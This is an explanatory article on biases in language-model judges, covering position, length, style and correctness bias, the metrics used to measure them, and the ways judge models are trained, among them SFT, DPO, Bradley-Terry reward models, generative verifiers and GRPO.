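# Do fine-tuned and reasoning judges reduce evaluator bias?

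## What are position, length and correctness biases, and how are they measured?

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model grade text, usually text that another language model has written. It spread because human experts understand what they read but are slow and expensive, while automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference, miss most of what makes a story or an explanation good. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model judge as an attempt to combine the experts' understanding with the metrics' scale.

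Developers use a judge's verdicts to rank systems, to pick the best of several answers a model has drafted to one question, and as a reward in training. In all these uses, a judge that errs in a consistent direction does more damage than one that errs at random, because consistent errors don't average out over thousands of verdicts.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest kind is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that has not been trained for the task. It receives a question, one or more answers and an instruction to assess them, and writes its verdict as ordinary text. A scalar reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single number instead of text (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). Developers train it to give higher numbers to answers people preferred. They also train text-writing models specifically to judge, partly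 in the hope of removing the errors that prompted judges make.

A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one, while a pointwise judge scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise judging becomes impractical with many systems because the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairings, 100 make 4,950). Pointwise judging needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores tend to drift when the judge model changes. Either kind of judge can also use a reference solution when one exists.

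A pairwise judge may have two options or three, the third being a tie. The number of options changes how the metrics are calculated.

### The biases

Take the question "What is 17 × 24?", to which the right answer is 408.

Position bias is a preference that depends on where an answer appears in the prompt. For example, if two answers reach 408 by the same working, a biased judge might pick whichever comes first, even when their order is swapped.

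Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. For example, a judge shows length bias if it prefers an answer that repeats its working in different words over one that gives the same working once.

Style bias is the same sort of error, but caused by formatting, tone or fluency. For example, a judge might see two answers with identical working and rate one higher because it puts the working under a bold heading and opens with a confident sentence.

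Correctness bias is a systematic tendency to accept or prefer wrong answers, especially well-presented ones. For example, a judge might mark a neatly presented calculation correct even though it adds 340 and 58 and gets 388.

Position bias is the easiest of these to test because an answer's position has no bearing on its quality, so any effect of order is an error. Length and style biases are harder to test. Answers are often longer because they contain more, and people prefer them too, so a judge that favours long answers may be right. To show length bias, a researcher needs either human verdicts on the same pairs or rewrites that change only the length, and such rewrites are difficult to make.

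A pointwise judge sees a single answer, so the order of two answers cannot sway it. Lukassen and colleagues left scalar reward models out of their experiment because five of its nine bias tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label. Length can still sway a pointwise judge, and Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models favoured longer responses.

These biases differ from random error. A noisy judge gives different verdicts on an identical prompt, and its mistakes fall on both sides, so they largely cancel in an average, while bias pushes verdicts in one direction. A judge can evidently be very repeatable and still strongly biased. In the reruns of *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between 0.13% and 0.24% of its verdicts, against 5 to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge*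 (2026) reports 908 cases in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. The two experiments used different material, so they do not amount to a single controlled result.

### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these errors in 2023. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges, which newer models have long since replaced.

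"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced two very similar answers, and showing each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first, and for Claude-v1 these made up 75% of all verdicts. Part of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A", since renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%. The paper describes the test as severe because even people sometimes could not tell the two answers apart.

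One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased the list items without adding information, and the rephrased list was placed before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

In a test of correctness bias, GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Prompting GPT-4 to work out its own solution first cut the failures to 6 of 20, although it often copied the mistake in the answer it was judging. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and then received that solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20. Twenty judgments are too few to give reliable percentages, so the direction of the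 result is more informative than its size.

Despite these biases, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of the pairs where neither declared a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). High overall agreement can coexist with large biases because in many pairs one answer is plainly better, and a preference for the first or longer answer then rarely decides the outcome.

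Zheng and colleagues also described the standard defence against position bias, which is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgements, and it can't reduce length, style or correctness bias because swapping the answers doesn't change their content.

### The metrics

Running every pair in both orders yields two measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer after the swap. (Some papers, including *Pinned and Still Unstable*, use the term for reruns of an unchanged prompt, which measure noise.) Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better answer in both orders; *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives the formula and calls it "consistent accuracy". Many papers report only ordinary accuracy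 from a single order, which is easy to confuse with position-consistent accuracy.

For two-way verdicts a simple identity connects them. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each in both orders, and must choose one answer every time. It is right in both orders on 60 pairs and wrong in both on 15, and on the remaining 25 it changes its mind. On each of those 25 it is right exactly once, because it has picked each answer once and only one of them is the better. That makes 2 × 60 + 25 = 145 correct verdicts out of 200, or 72.5%. In general:

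average single-order accuracy = position-consistent accuracy + ½ × flip rate

Here 72.5% = 60% + ½ × 25%. Two extreme judges show what the measures pick up.

| Judge, on 100 pairs | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict flips | Average single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 15 | 25 | 72.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Always picks the first slot | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |

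A judge that picks at random scores 50% on single-order accuracy and 25% on position-consistent accuracy, so a position-consistent score of 45% is well above chance, even if it looks low beside a single-order score of 60%. The random judge also has a flip rate of 50% despite having no position bias. Flip rate therefore mixes bias with noise, and separating them requires checking which slot the flips favour. If 20 of the 25 flips in the example favoured the first slot and 5 the second, the first slot won 115 of the 200 verdicts, or 57.5%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures position bias as the distance of this share from one half, which is 0.075 here.

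The identity fails if the judge can declare a tie. Its verdict can then change from the worse answer to a tie, which counts as a flip even though the judge was wrong both times.

The robustness rate is the share of a judge's verdicts that stay the same after a change that should not matter. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures it with a test suite called CALM, which inserts one cue, such as padding, an emotional tone or a fake citation, into a pair of answers and has the judge compare them again. If the change is a swap of the answers' order, the robustness rate equals one minus the flip rate.

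Ye and colleagues also sent each prompt again unchanged to measure a consistency rate, which can be compared with the robustness rate. GPT-4o repeated 99.8% of its verdicts on questions with a definite answer. It kept 97.7% of them when padding lengthened the worse answer, but only 69.9% when a rewrite gave one of the answers an emotional tone. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the robustness rate from the consistency rate and call the difference "excess", meaning the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond those that would have changed anyway. GPT-4o's excess for emotional tone is about 30 points, so bias accounts for nearly all of the changed verdicts.

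A judge can have a high robustness rate and still be biased. CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding will still choose the better one and appear perfectly robust. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer as well.

### Do current judges still have these biases?

Position bias varies widely between judges, in both size and direction. The broadest recent evidence on human disagreement comes from Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026). *PRIMEAPE* compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with ties allowed. When shown each pair in both orders, the judges on average chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of decisions, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose the first answer both times in 45.7% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2.2%, while GPT-5 slightly favoured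 the second.

The direction of a model's position bias can change from one task to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot in *PRIMEAPE*, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first answer won a majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. On the summaries in *BayesJudge*, the same model chose the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. A correction fitted on one task could therefore increase the bias on another.

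Mikhailov and colleagues also found a length effect. When the annotators called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from a judge unaffected by length. The gap was smaller across all comparisons, where judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people disappeared when the two answers were similar in length and reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. The study used natural answers, in which length and content vary together, and only one annotator labeled each pair before a second person reviewed it. The longer answer may therefore have been slightly better in some of the pairs that annotators called ties.

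Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026 and found a very different figure, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. This is weak evidence that length bias is solved. They warn that the result holds for one prompt and one way of measuring, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. It is also hard to reconcile with *PRIMEAPE*, where people preferred the longer answer more often than not, so a judge that matched them should show some correlation.

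The results for position bias are better. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which was also the most repeatable judge they tested. Order matters more on hard material, with the median flip rate rising from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on pairs that differ in correctness. Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM's tests on five models from 2026 and found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21 and 37 for two models from 2024.

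The same five models now penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. When padding was added to the better answer, all five switched away from that answer often enough to be classed as biased. It is debatable whether this is a bias, since padding makes an answer less clear and a reader might mark it down too. Sensitivity to emotional tone had not weakened since 2024.

### Benchmarks for judges

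Tests of correctness and style require pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance. Research on trained judges repeatedly uses four collections of such pairs.

- *JudgeBench* (2024) consists of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels that record which answer is objectively correct.
- PPE Correctness, part of a suite named Preference Proxy Evaluations, sets correct against incorrect model answers to questions from established benchmarks with checkable solutions.
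- RM-Bench varies the style of the answers, to see whether a judge still recognises the better content when the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation.
- LLMBar has 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other departs from it, sometimes in a more engaging tone.

*JudgeBench* was hard enough when it appeared that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the benchmark's labels. Those tests counted one verdict per pair, which is more lenient than position-consistent accuracy.

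## How is a judge model fine-tuned?

Developers fine-tune a judge by continuing a model's training on thousands of example judgments until it produces similar ones. This changes the model itself, whereas prompting changes only the instructions.

### Building the training examples

Developers first collect questions, usually from public instruction datasets or chatbot logs. One or more language models answer each question, and the developers pair up the answers.

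Each pair then needs a verdict. People can supply it, and for a question like "What is 17 × 24?" a program can check which answer is 408. For open-ended questions, the cheapest source is a stronger language model, called the teacher, which writes a verdict and its reasons. Collections of human verdicts rarely include reasons, which are expensive for people to write, so developers who have human verdicts often still use a teacher to write the reasons.

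The next step is to set the prompt format, which determines the judge's input (the question, the answers, and perhaps a list of criteria or a reference solution) and its output (a choice, a score, an explanation). A language model generates text in order, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot influence it.

The simplest way to train on these examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate them. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ a judgment worth imitating and π(y⁺ | x) the probability that the model writes this judgment when it sees the prompt. The loss on one example is

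L(SFT) = −log π(y⁺ | x)

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which makes the judgment more probable. The probability of a whole judgment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The loss is therefore a sum over tokens, and the few tokens that state the verdict contribute little to it when the explanation is long.

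### The first generation

In 2023 several groups used SFT to build judges that could replace GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at lower cost. PandaLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and JudgeLM were the best known.

| Judge | Base model | Source of the judgments | What the judge writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 | A choice between two answers, with reasons |
| Auto-J | Llama 2, 13 billion | GPT-4 | A choice between two answers or a score for one, with a critique |
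| Prometheus | Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion | GPT-4 | A score from 1 to 5 under criteria given in the prompt, with feedback |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna, 7, 13 and 33 billion | GPT-4 | A score for each of two answers, then optional reasons |

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) studied how training data affects a judge's biases. They took 105,000 questions from public collections, gathered answers from 11 open models and had GPT-4 score randomly chosen pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. The judgments cost about $4,000. The researchers kept 5,000 of the questions for testing.

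The training partly taught the model to follow the required format. Vicuna-13B failed to produce a usable pair of scores on 77% of the test questions before fine-tuning, and on none of them afterward.

JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, mainly for speed. On eight GPUs, the smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes without reasons and in 50 minutes with them. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that explains before it scores. It agreed with GPT-4 about as much as the score-first version did. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict almost as often (25.6% of pairs against 26.6%), but the changes favoured the answer shown first much less strongly.

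### JudgeLM's three changes to the data

The first change, swap augmentation, targets position bias. It adds copies of training examples with the two answers in reverse order and their scores swapped to match. The same answer wins in the original and the copy, so an answer's position no longer helps the model predict the winner.

Reference support means adding a reference answer to the prompt and training the judge on the verdict GPT-4 gave when it had that reference. It is meant to correct what Zhu and colleagues call knowledge bias, where a judge grades badly because it lacks the relevant facts. GPT-4 changed its scores on most pairs of answers when it was given a reference.

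Fine-tuning can make a judge dependent on the prompt format it was trained on, which Zhu and colleagues call format bias. To counter this, they used reference drop, which removes the reference from a random share of the training examples and pairs those examples with verdicts GPT-4 gave without a reference.

Each change was tested on the 7-billion-parameter model with 3,500 training examples. In the table, "same verdict" is the share of answer pairs on which the judge's verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. The last two columns split the remaining pairs by which position the judge favoured. All figures are percentages.

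| Training data | References at test time | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict | Favoured first slot | Favoured second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No | 75.9 | 73.5 | 19.8 | 6.7 |
| No references, swapped copies added | No | 76.5 | 78.9 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| References | Yes | 80.2 | 81.2 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| No references | Yes | 73.1 | 67.8 | 29.4 | 2.8 |
| References | No | 75.7 | 73.4 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
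| References on some examples | No | 76.9 | 77.1 | 17.3 | 5.6 |
| References on some examples | Yes | 80.4 | 81.2 | 11.5 | 7.3 |

Swapping the order of the answers raised the judge's consistency by 5.4 points but barely changed its agreement with GPT-4. References improved both measures more, provided the judge had trained with them. A judge trained without references got worse when given them, and it favoured the first answer in 29.4% of pairs.

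Zhu and colleagues also report that a judge trained with references fails when tested without them, but their numbers support this only weakly. Without references, that judge agreed with GPT-4 on 75.7% of pairs, practically the same as a judge that had never seen a reference (75.9%). It did worse than it had with references, but it also had less information. Reference drop produced one judge that worked both with and without references.

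The three changes mattered less with more training data. Trained on 100,000 examples without them, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict after a swap on 82.6% of pairs, and the 33-billion-parameter model did so on 87.9%. The main models, which used all three changes, reached 83.6% and 91.4% when tested without references, but their agreement with GPT-4 was 1 to 3 points lower. For the smaller model, extra data produced most of the gain in consistency that swapping had produced in the ablation.

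Zhu and colleagues also point out that JudgeLM agrees with its teacher, GPT-4, about 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time on MT-Bench. These figures measure different things, because a judge that closely matches GPT-4 can also share its mistakes. On PandaLM's test set, which has human labels, the largest JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, so a student can outperform its teacher on a particular test.

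### How a judge inherits its teacher's biases

Under SFT, a judge's loss falls whenever it matches its teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. Suppose a teacher picks the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs of equally good answers. Length then predicts the teacher's verdict, so a student that favours long answers will have a lower loss than one that ignores length. Random mistakes don't transfer this way because nothing in the prompt predicts them. A student trained on verdicts like GPT-4's in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues would likewise learn to accept wrong answers.

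Position bias is easier to keep out. The same answer should win in both orders, so developers can balance the data by swapping the answers, without knowing which is better. JudgeLM does not seem to have copied GPT-4's position bias. When the order changed, GPT-4 shifted its verdict towards the second position in 8.1% of pairs and towards the first in 6.1%. The largest JudgeLM favoured the first position instead (5.6% against 3.1%) and was more consistent overall. Swapping does not reduce a bias towards long or confidently written answers, either in training or at test time.

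Training a judge on human verdicts avoids the teacher's biases but introduces the annotators' biases. For example, a judge trained on the annotators' choices in *PRIMEAPE* would learn some of their preference for longer answers, whether or not that preference is justified.

### Sorting judgments into right and wrong

Developers can limit the bias a judge inherits from its teacher by checking the teacher's verdicts against another source. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* describes the usual procedure. Developers start with pairs of answers in which the better one is already known, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a question with a checkable solution. The teacher judges each pair, and the developers compare its verdict with the known one.

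Say answer A reaches 408 and answer B reaches 388, and a teacher judges the pair 20 times with some randomness in its sampling. If it picks A 15 times, the developers have 15 right judgments and 5 wrong ones. SFT uses the right ones and throws the others away. (Auto-J's training data went through a filter of this kind.) Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both, in pairs of a right judgment y⁺ and a wrong judgment y⁻ on the same prompt:

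L(DPO) = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each ratio measures how much the model's probability of giving a judgment has changed since training began. The loss falls when the ratio for the right judgment rises relative to the ratio for the wrong one.

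At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right judgment and halves the probability of the wrong one, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22. Developers usually choose a smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point. *JURIST* (2026), which trains small judges for computer code, uses 0.1.

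The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even if both judgments become less probable, as long as the wrong one drops further. Many recipes add the SFT loss to prevent this.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, explain why imitation alone may teach a judge little. Correct judgments of two different pairs can differ only in the answer numbers, as with "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped. A model can therefore lower its SFT loss considerably by learning the shared wording, without learning to tell which answer has the errors. In a DPO pair, the shared wording largely cancels out.

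The judge Con-J started from a 7-billion-parameter model and learned from its own sorted judgments. On text-writing pairs, its accuracy was 53.6% before training, 54.6% after SFT alone and 72.4% with DPO. On mathematics, the figures were 63.4%, 64.2% and 85.0%. The comparison probably overstates DPO's advantage over SFT, because SFT trained the model to imitate judgments it could already write, which left it little to learn.

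Sorting sampled judgments into correct and incorrect ones fails when every sample for a pair of answers reaches the same verdict. In that case, Ye, Li and colleagues told the model which answer to favour and had it write a judgment to fit, once with the right hint and once with the wrong one. *Think-J* (2025) trains a separate critic model to write the missing kind of judgment. Both methods yield a correct and an incorrect judgment, but the generated explanations justify a verdict fixed in advance.

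The filter also checks only the verdict, so bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict passes. As Con-J trained on more pairs, GPT-4o rated its explanations as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one case, a team had to build 2,000 metres of line in five days and had averaged 350 metres a day over the first three. One answer miscalculated the daily average still needed as 700 metres, while the other correctly gave 475. Con-J chose the correct answer, but its explanation called both accurate and compared their presentation.

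A judge can learn a bias even when every training label is correct. Ye, Li and colleagues took mathematics pairs in which the preferred answer was always the correct one, and padded the correct answer in some of them with a rephrasing that added no information. They then tested judges on pairs in which the wrong answer was padded. Once more than about a third of the training pairs were padded, judges trained to give only a verdict did significantly worse on this test than judges trained to explain their verdicts too. A scalar reward model also did worse than the explaining judge. On unaltered pairs, training with explanations made little difference. Writing out reasons evidently gave some protection, but padding still affected every judge because it predicted the correct labels in training.

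Some recipes use DPO without any outside verdict. In *FairJudge* (2026), the preferred judgment comes from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. This objective raises the probability of the teacher's judgments, so the judge learns the teacher's biases, as it does under SFT.

### Pairs with a built-in winner

Known verdicts are scarce for open-ended questions. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided human labels by constructing pairs of answers in which one should be worse. A language model answers the original instruction, then writes a similar instruction and answers that one as well as it can. If the original question is "What is 17 × 24?", the altered one might be "What is 17 × 42?", and a clear, well-explained answer of 714 becomes the losing answer to the original.

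This makes the losing answer wrong but not badly written. When the researchers asked for a bad answer instead, the resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The judge trained with the main method scored about 84%.

In each round of training, the current judge assesses each pair up to 15 times. The researchers keep one judgment that picks the intended winner, or drop the pair if there is none. They balance the data so that the winner appears equally often in the first and second positions, then train the original model on it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The improved judge writes the judgments for the next round.

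Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round of fine-tuning and 88.3% after five. Training on about 10,000 human-labelled examples gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% after four. SFT can therefore produce large gains, though the Con-J comparison might suggest otherwise. The two studies used very different models and tests.

The gain was much smaller on MT-Bench, where agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0% and position-consistent accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. For two-way verdicts, these figures imply a flip rate of 18% before training and about 21% after, so training made the judge no less sensitive to order. Its accuracy was nearly the same whichever slot held the better answer, so the flips did not favour either slot.

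*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, warns that repeated rounds of self-training could amplify the first model's biases. Building a winner into each pair of answers gives some protection, because the judgment has to match a label that the judge did not choose. But the label only records which answer addresses the question, so it does not correct the judge when both answers address it and one is padded.

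### Larger and more varied preference sets

Later methods mostly combine these elements at a larger scale. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that judges trained on fewer than 100,000 examples of a single task often did poorly on other tasks. They built 680,000 DPO pairs covering pairwise choices, single ratings and yes-or-no classification. Their teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged each prompt 20 times, and they sorted its judgments by whether they matched human or model labels.

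About 70% of the training pairs contain an explanation and a verdict. Another 15% contain only the verdict, which keeps the explanation from outweighing the verdict tokens in training. In the remaining 15%, the judge has to reconstruct the answers from a correct judgment of them. The training loss combines DPO and SFT.

On seven pairwise benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.3% before training, 73.2% after SFT alone and 80.9% with the full recipe. Leaving out the verdict-only pairs lowered the full-recipe average to 76.3%, while leaving out the reconstruction task lowered it by less than a point. For most of the benchmarks, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran both answer orders and reported the better result, which gives an order-sensitive judge a higher score than position-consistent accuracy would.

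Other recent work varies the same steps. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) uses SFT on GPT-4o's judgments, collected with randomly reworded prompts, and then DPO. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies the cycle of synthetic pairs and self-training to models that judge answers about images. *JURIST* tries DPO, a method that needs no matched pairs, and another that needs no frozen reference model. It also tries GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge writes a group of judgments (16 here) and learns from how they compare. Reinforcement learning needs only the known verdict for each pair, so developers don't have to collect explanations from a teacher.

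## How do generative reward models and reasoning judges reach a score?

Unlike a scalar reward model, which outputs a number, a generative reward model writes text. Its score comes from the words it writes or from the probability it assigns to them. Many fine-tuned judges, such as Con-J, are also generative reward models because developers can use their verdicts as rewards. Reasoning judges are generative too, but their training also shapes the chain of thought before the verdict.

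### Scalar reward models

A language model represents its input text as a list of numbers, and its last layer converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers add an output layer that converts the list into a single number, the score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds this layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and computes the score at the token that ends the answer.

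The training data record which of two answers people preferred, so developers need a rule that connects preferences to scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, the probability that people prefer a₁ to a₂ is

P(a₁ beats a₂) = σ( r(q, a₁) − r(q, a₂) )

where σ is again the logistic function. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the loss as

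L(BT) = −log σ( r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻) )

Suppose a model scores the answer 408 at 2.0 and the answer 388 at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives a predicted probability of 0.82 that people prefer 408, and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the difference. A score therefore means little without another score on the same question.

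Like other pointwise judges, a scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the order of responses can't affect its scores. Length and style can still bias them, and the model writes no explanation that might reveal such a bias.

### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, replaced the extra output layer with an ordinary question. Their judge reads a problem and one proposed solution, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They trained it with SFT to write "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. Its score is the probability of the first word:

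s(q, a) = p("Yes" | q, a)

The probability is more useful than the word alone. If a model drafts ten solutions and the judge would answer "Yes" to six, the probabilities still rank those six.

In a second version, the judge writes a rationale v, which checks the solution step by step, before it answers the question. The score then depends on the rationale as well:

s(q, a, v) = p("Yes" | q, a, v)

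One rationale may contain a mistake, so Zhang and colleagues sample K of them, normally 32, and average the probabilities:

s̄(q, a) = (1/K) × Σ p("Yes" | q, a, vₖ)

Suppose an answer adds 340 and 58 and gets 388, and K is 4. The judge catches the error in three rationales, which lead to probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 for "Yes". It misses the error in the fourth, which leads to 0.90. The average is 1.00 / 4 = 0.25, so the judge rejects the answer, although it would have accepted it based on the fourth rationale alone.

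One real example concerns a man who replaces cable television with streaming. Two of the services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, but the solution lists the pair at $8 instead of $16. A scalar model gave this solution 0.999, while the averaged generative score was 0.0015. In another example, the solution contains a slip in simplifying the equation of a line. The scalar score was 0.827 and the generative score was 0.438, which is below one half but far from a confident rejection. The examples illustrate the method and were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often it works.

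For mathematics, the judge learned from rationales that a language model had written. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping only the rationales with a correct final verdict still left many poor ones, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They therefore gave the model a correct reference solution while it wrote the rationales, and then applied the filter. They trained the judge without the reference, since it would not have one in use. They also added problem-solving examples to the training data, on the theory that solving and checking draw on the same skills.

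### Turning a comparison into a reward

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to pairs of answers. The judge reads both and writes the label of the better one, either immediately or after reasoning. Without reasoning, the probability of the label measures how strongly the judge prefers that answer. With reasoning, the researchers took a majority vote over 32 sampled judgments.

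The reasoning version was trained on its own judgments, which were marked right or wrong by checking them against the known winners. On new pairs from the training dataset, SFT on the right judgments did not improve accuracy, which was 67.4% compared with about 67.8% before training. DPO on both right and wrong judgments reached 73.9%, about the same as a scalar model built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. Con-J had shown the same contrast between SFT and DPO.

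A policy in training needs a number for each answer. Mahan and colleagues obtain one by comparing the answer with a fixed reference answer and turning the Bradley-Terry formula around. If p is the probability that the new answer is better, then

r(q, a) − r(q, a_ref) = log( p / (1 − p) )

If 24 of 32 judgments favour the new answer, p is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. The judge reads the two answers one after the other, so this reward can have position bias, unlike the output of a scalar model.

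### Making judgment checkable

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics because a program can compare a model's final answer with the right one. Developers can train a judge in a similar way if they already know which of two answers is better. A program can't check the judge's written reasoning, but it can check whether the final verdict picks the better answer.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built 22,000 such pairs. About 17,000 start from real chatbot prompts, and the losing answer responds to an altered version of the prompt, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. In the other 5,000, the losing answer reaches the wrong result on a mathematics problem. The judge receives a reward of

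R = 1 if its verdict matches the known winner, and 0 otherwise

The judge writes its own explanations, and training makes those that end in the right verdict more likely. J1 can also require the right verdict with the two responses shown in both orders before giving the reward.

### How GRPO trains a judge

GRPO, which stands for group relative policy optimization, has the judge write G judgments of the same pair with some randomness. A program gives each judgment a reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm compares this reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

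Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean of R₁…R_G ) / ( standard deviation of R₁…R_G )

Suppose the judge assesses the answers 408 and 388 four times and picks 408 in three of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct judgment has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. The possible results for a group of four are:

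| Correct judgments | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | none in the group |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training, while a pair that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong has none. Some recipes give a wrong verdict a reward of −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the advantages because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.

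Training then raises the probability of the tokens in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the judgment was written. GRPO maximises the average over tokens and judgments of

min( ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL

The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets ε to 0.2, so making a token in a correct judgment more probable brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. KL measures how far the judge has moved from a frozen copy of itself, and β (here 0.001) sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

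GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage Aᵢ, so when a judgment contains a false statement but ends with the right letter, training makes the false statement more probable along with the rest.

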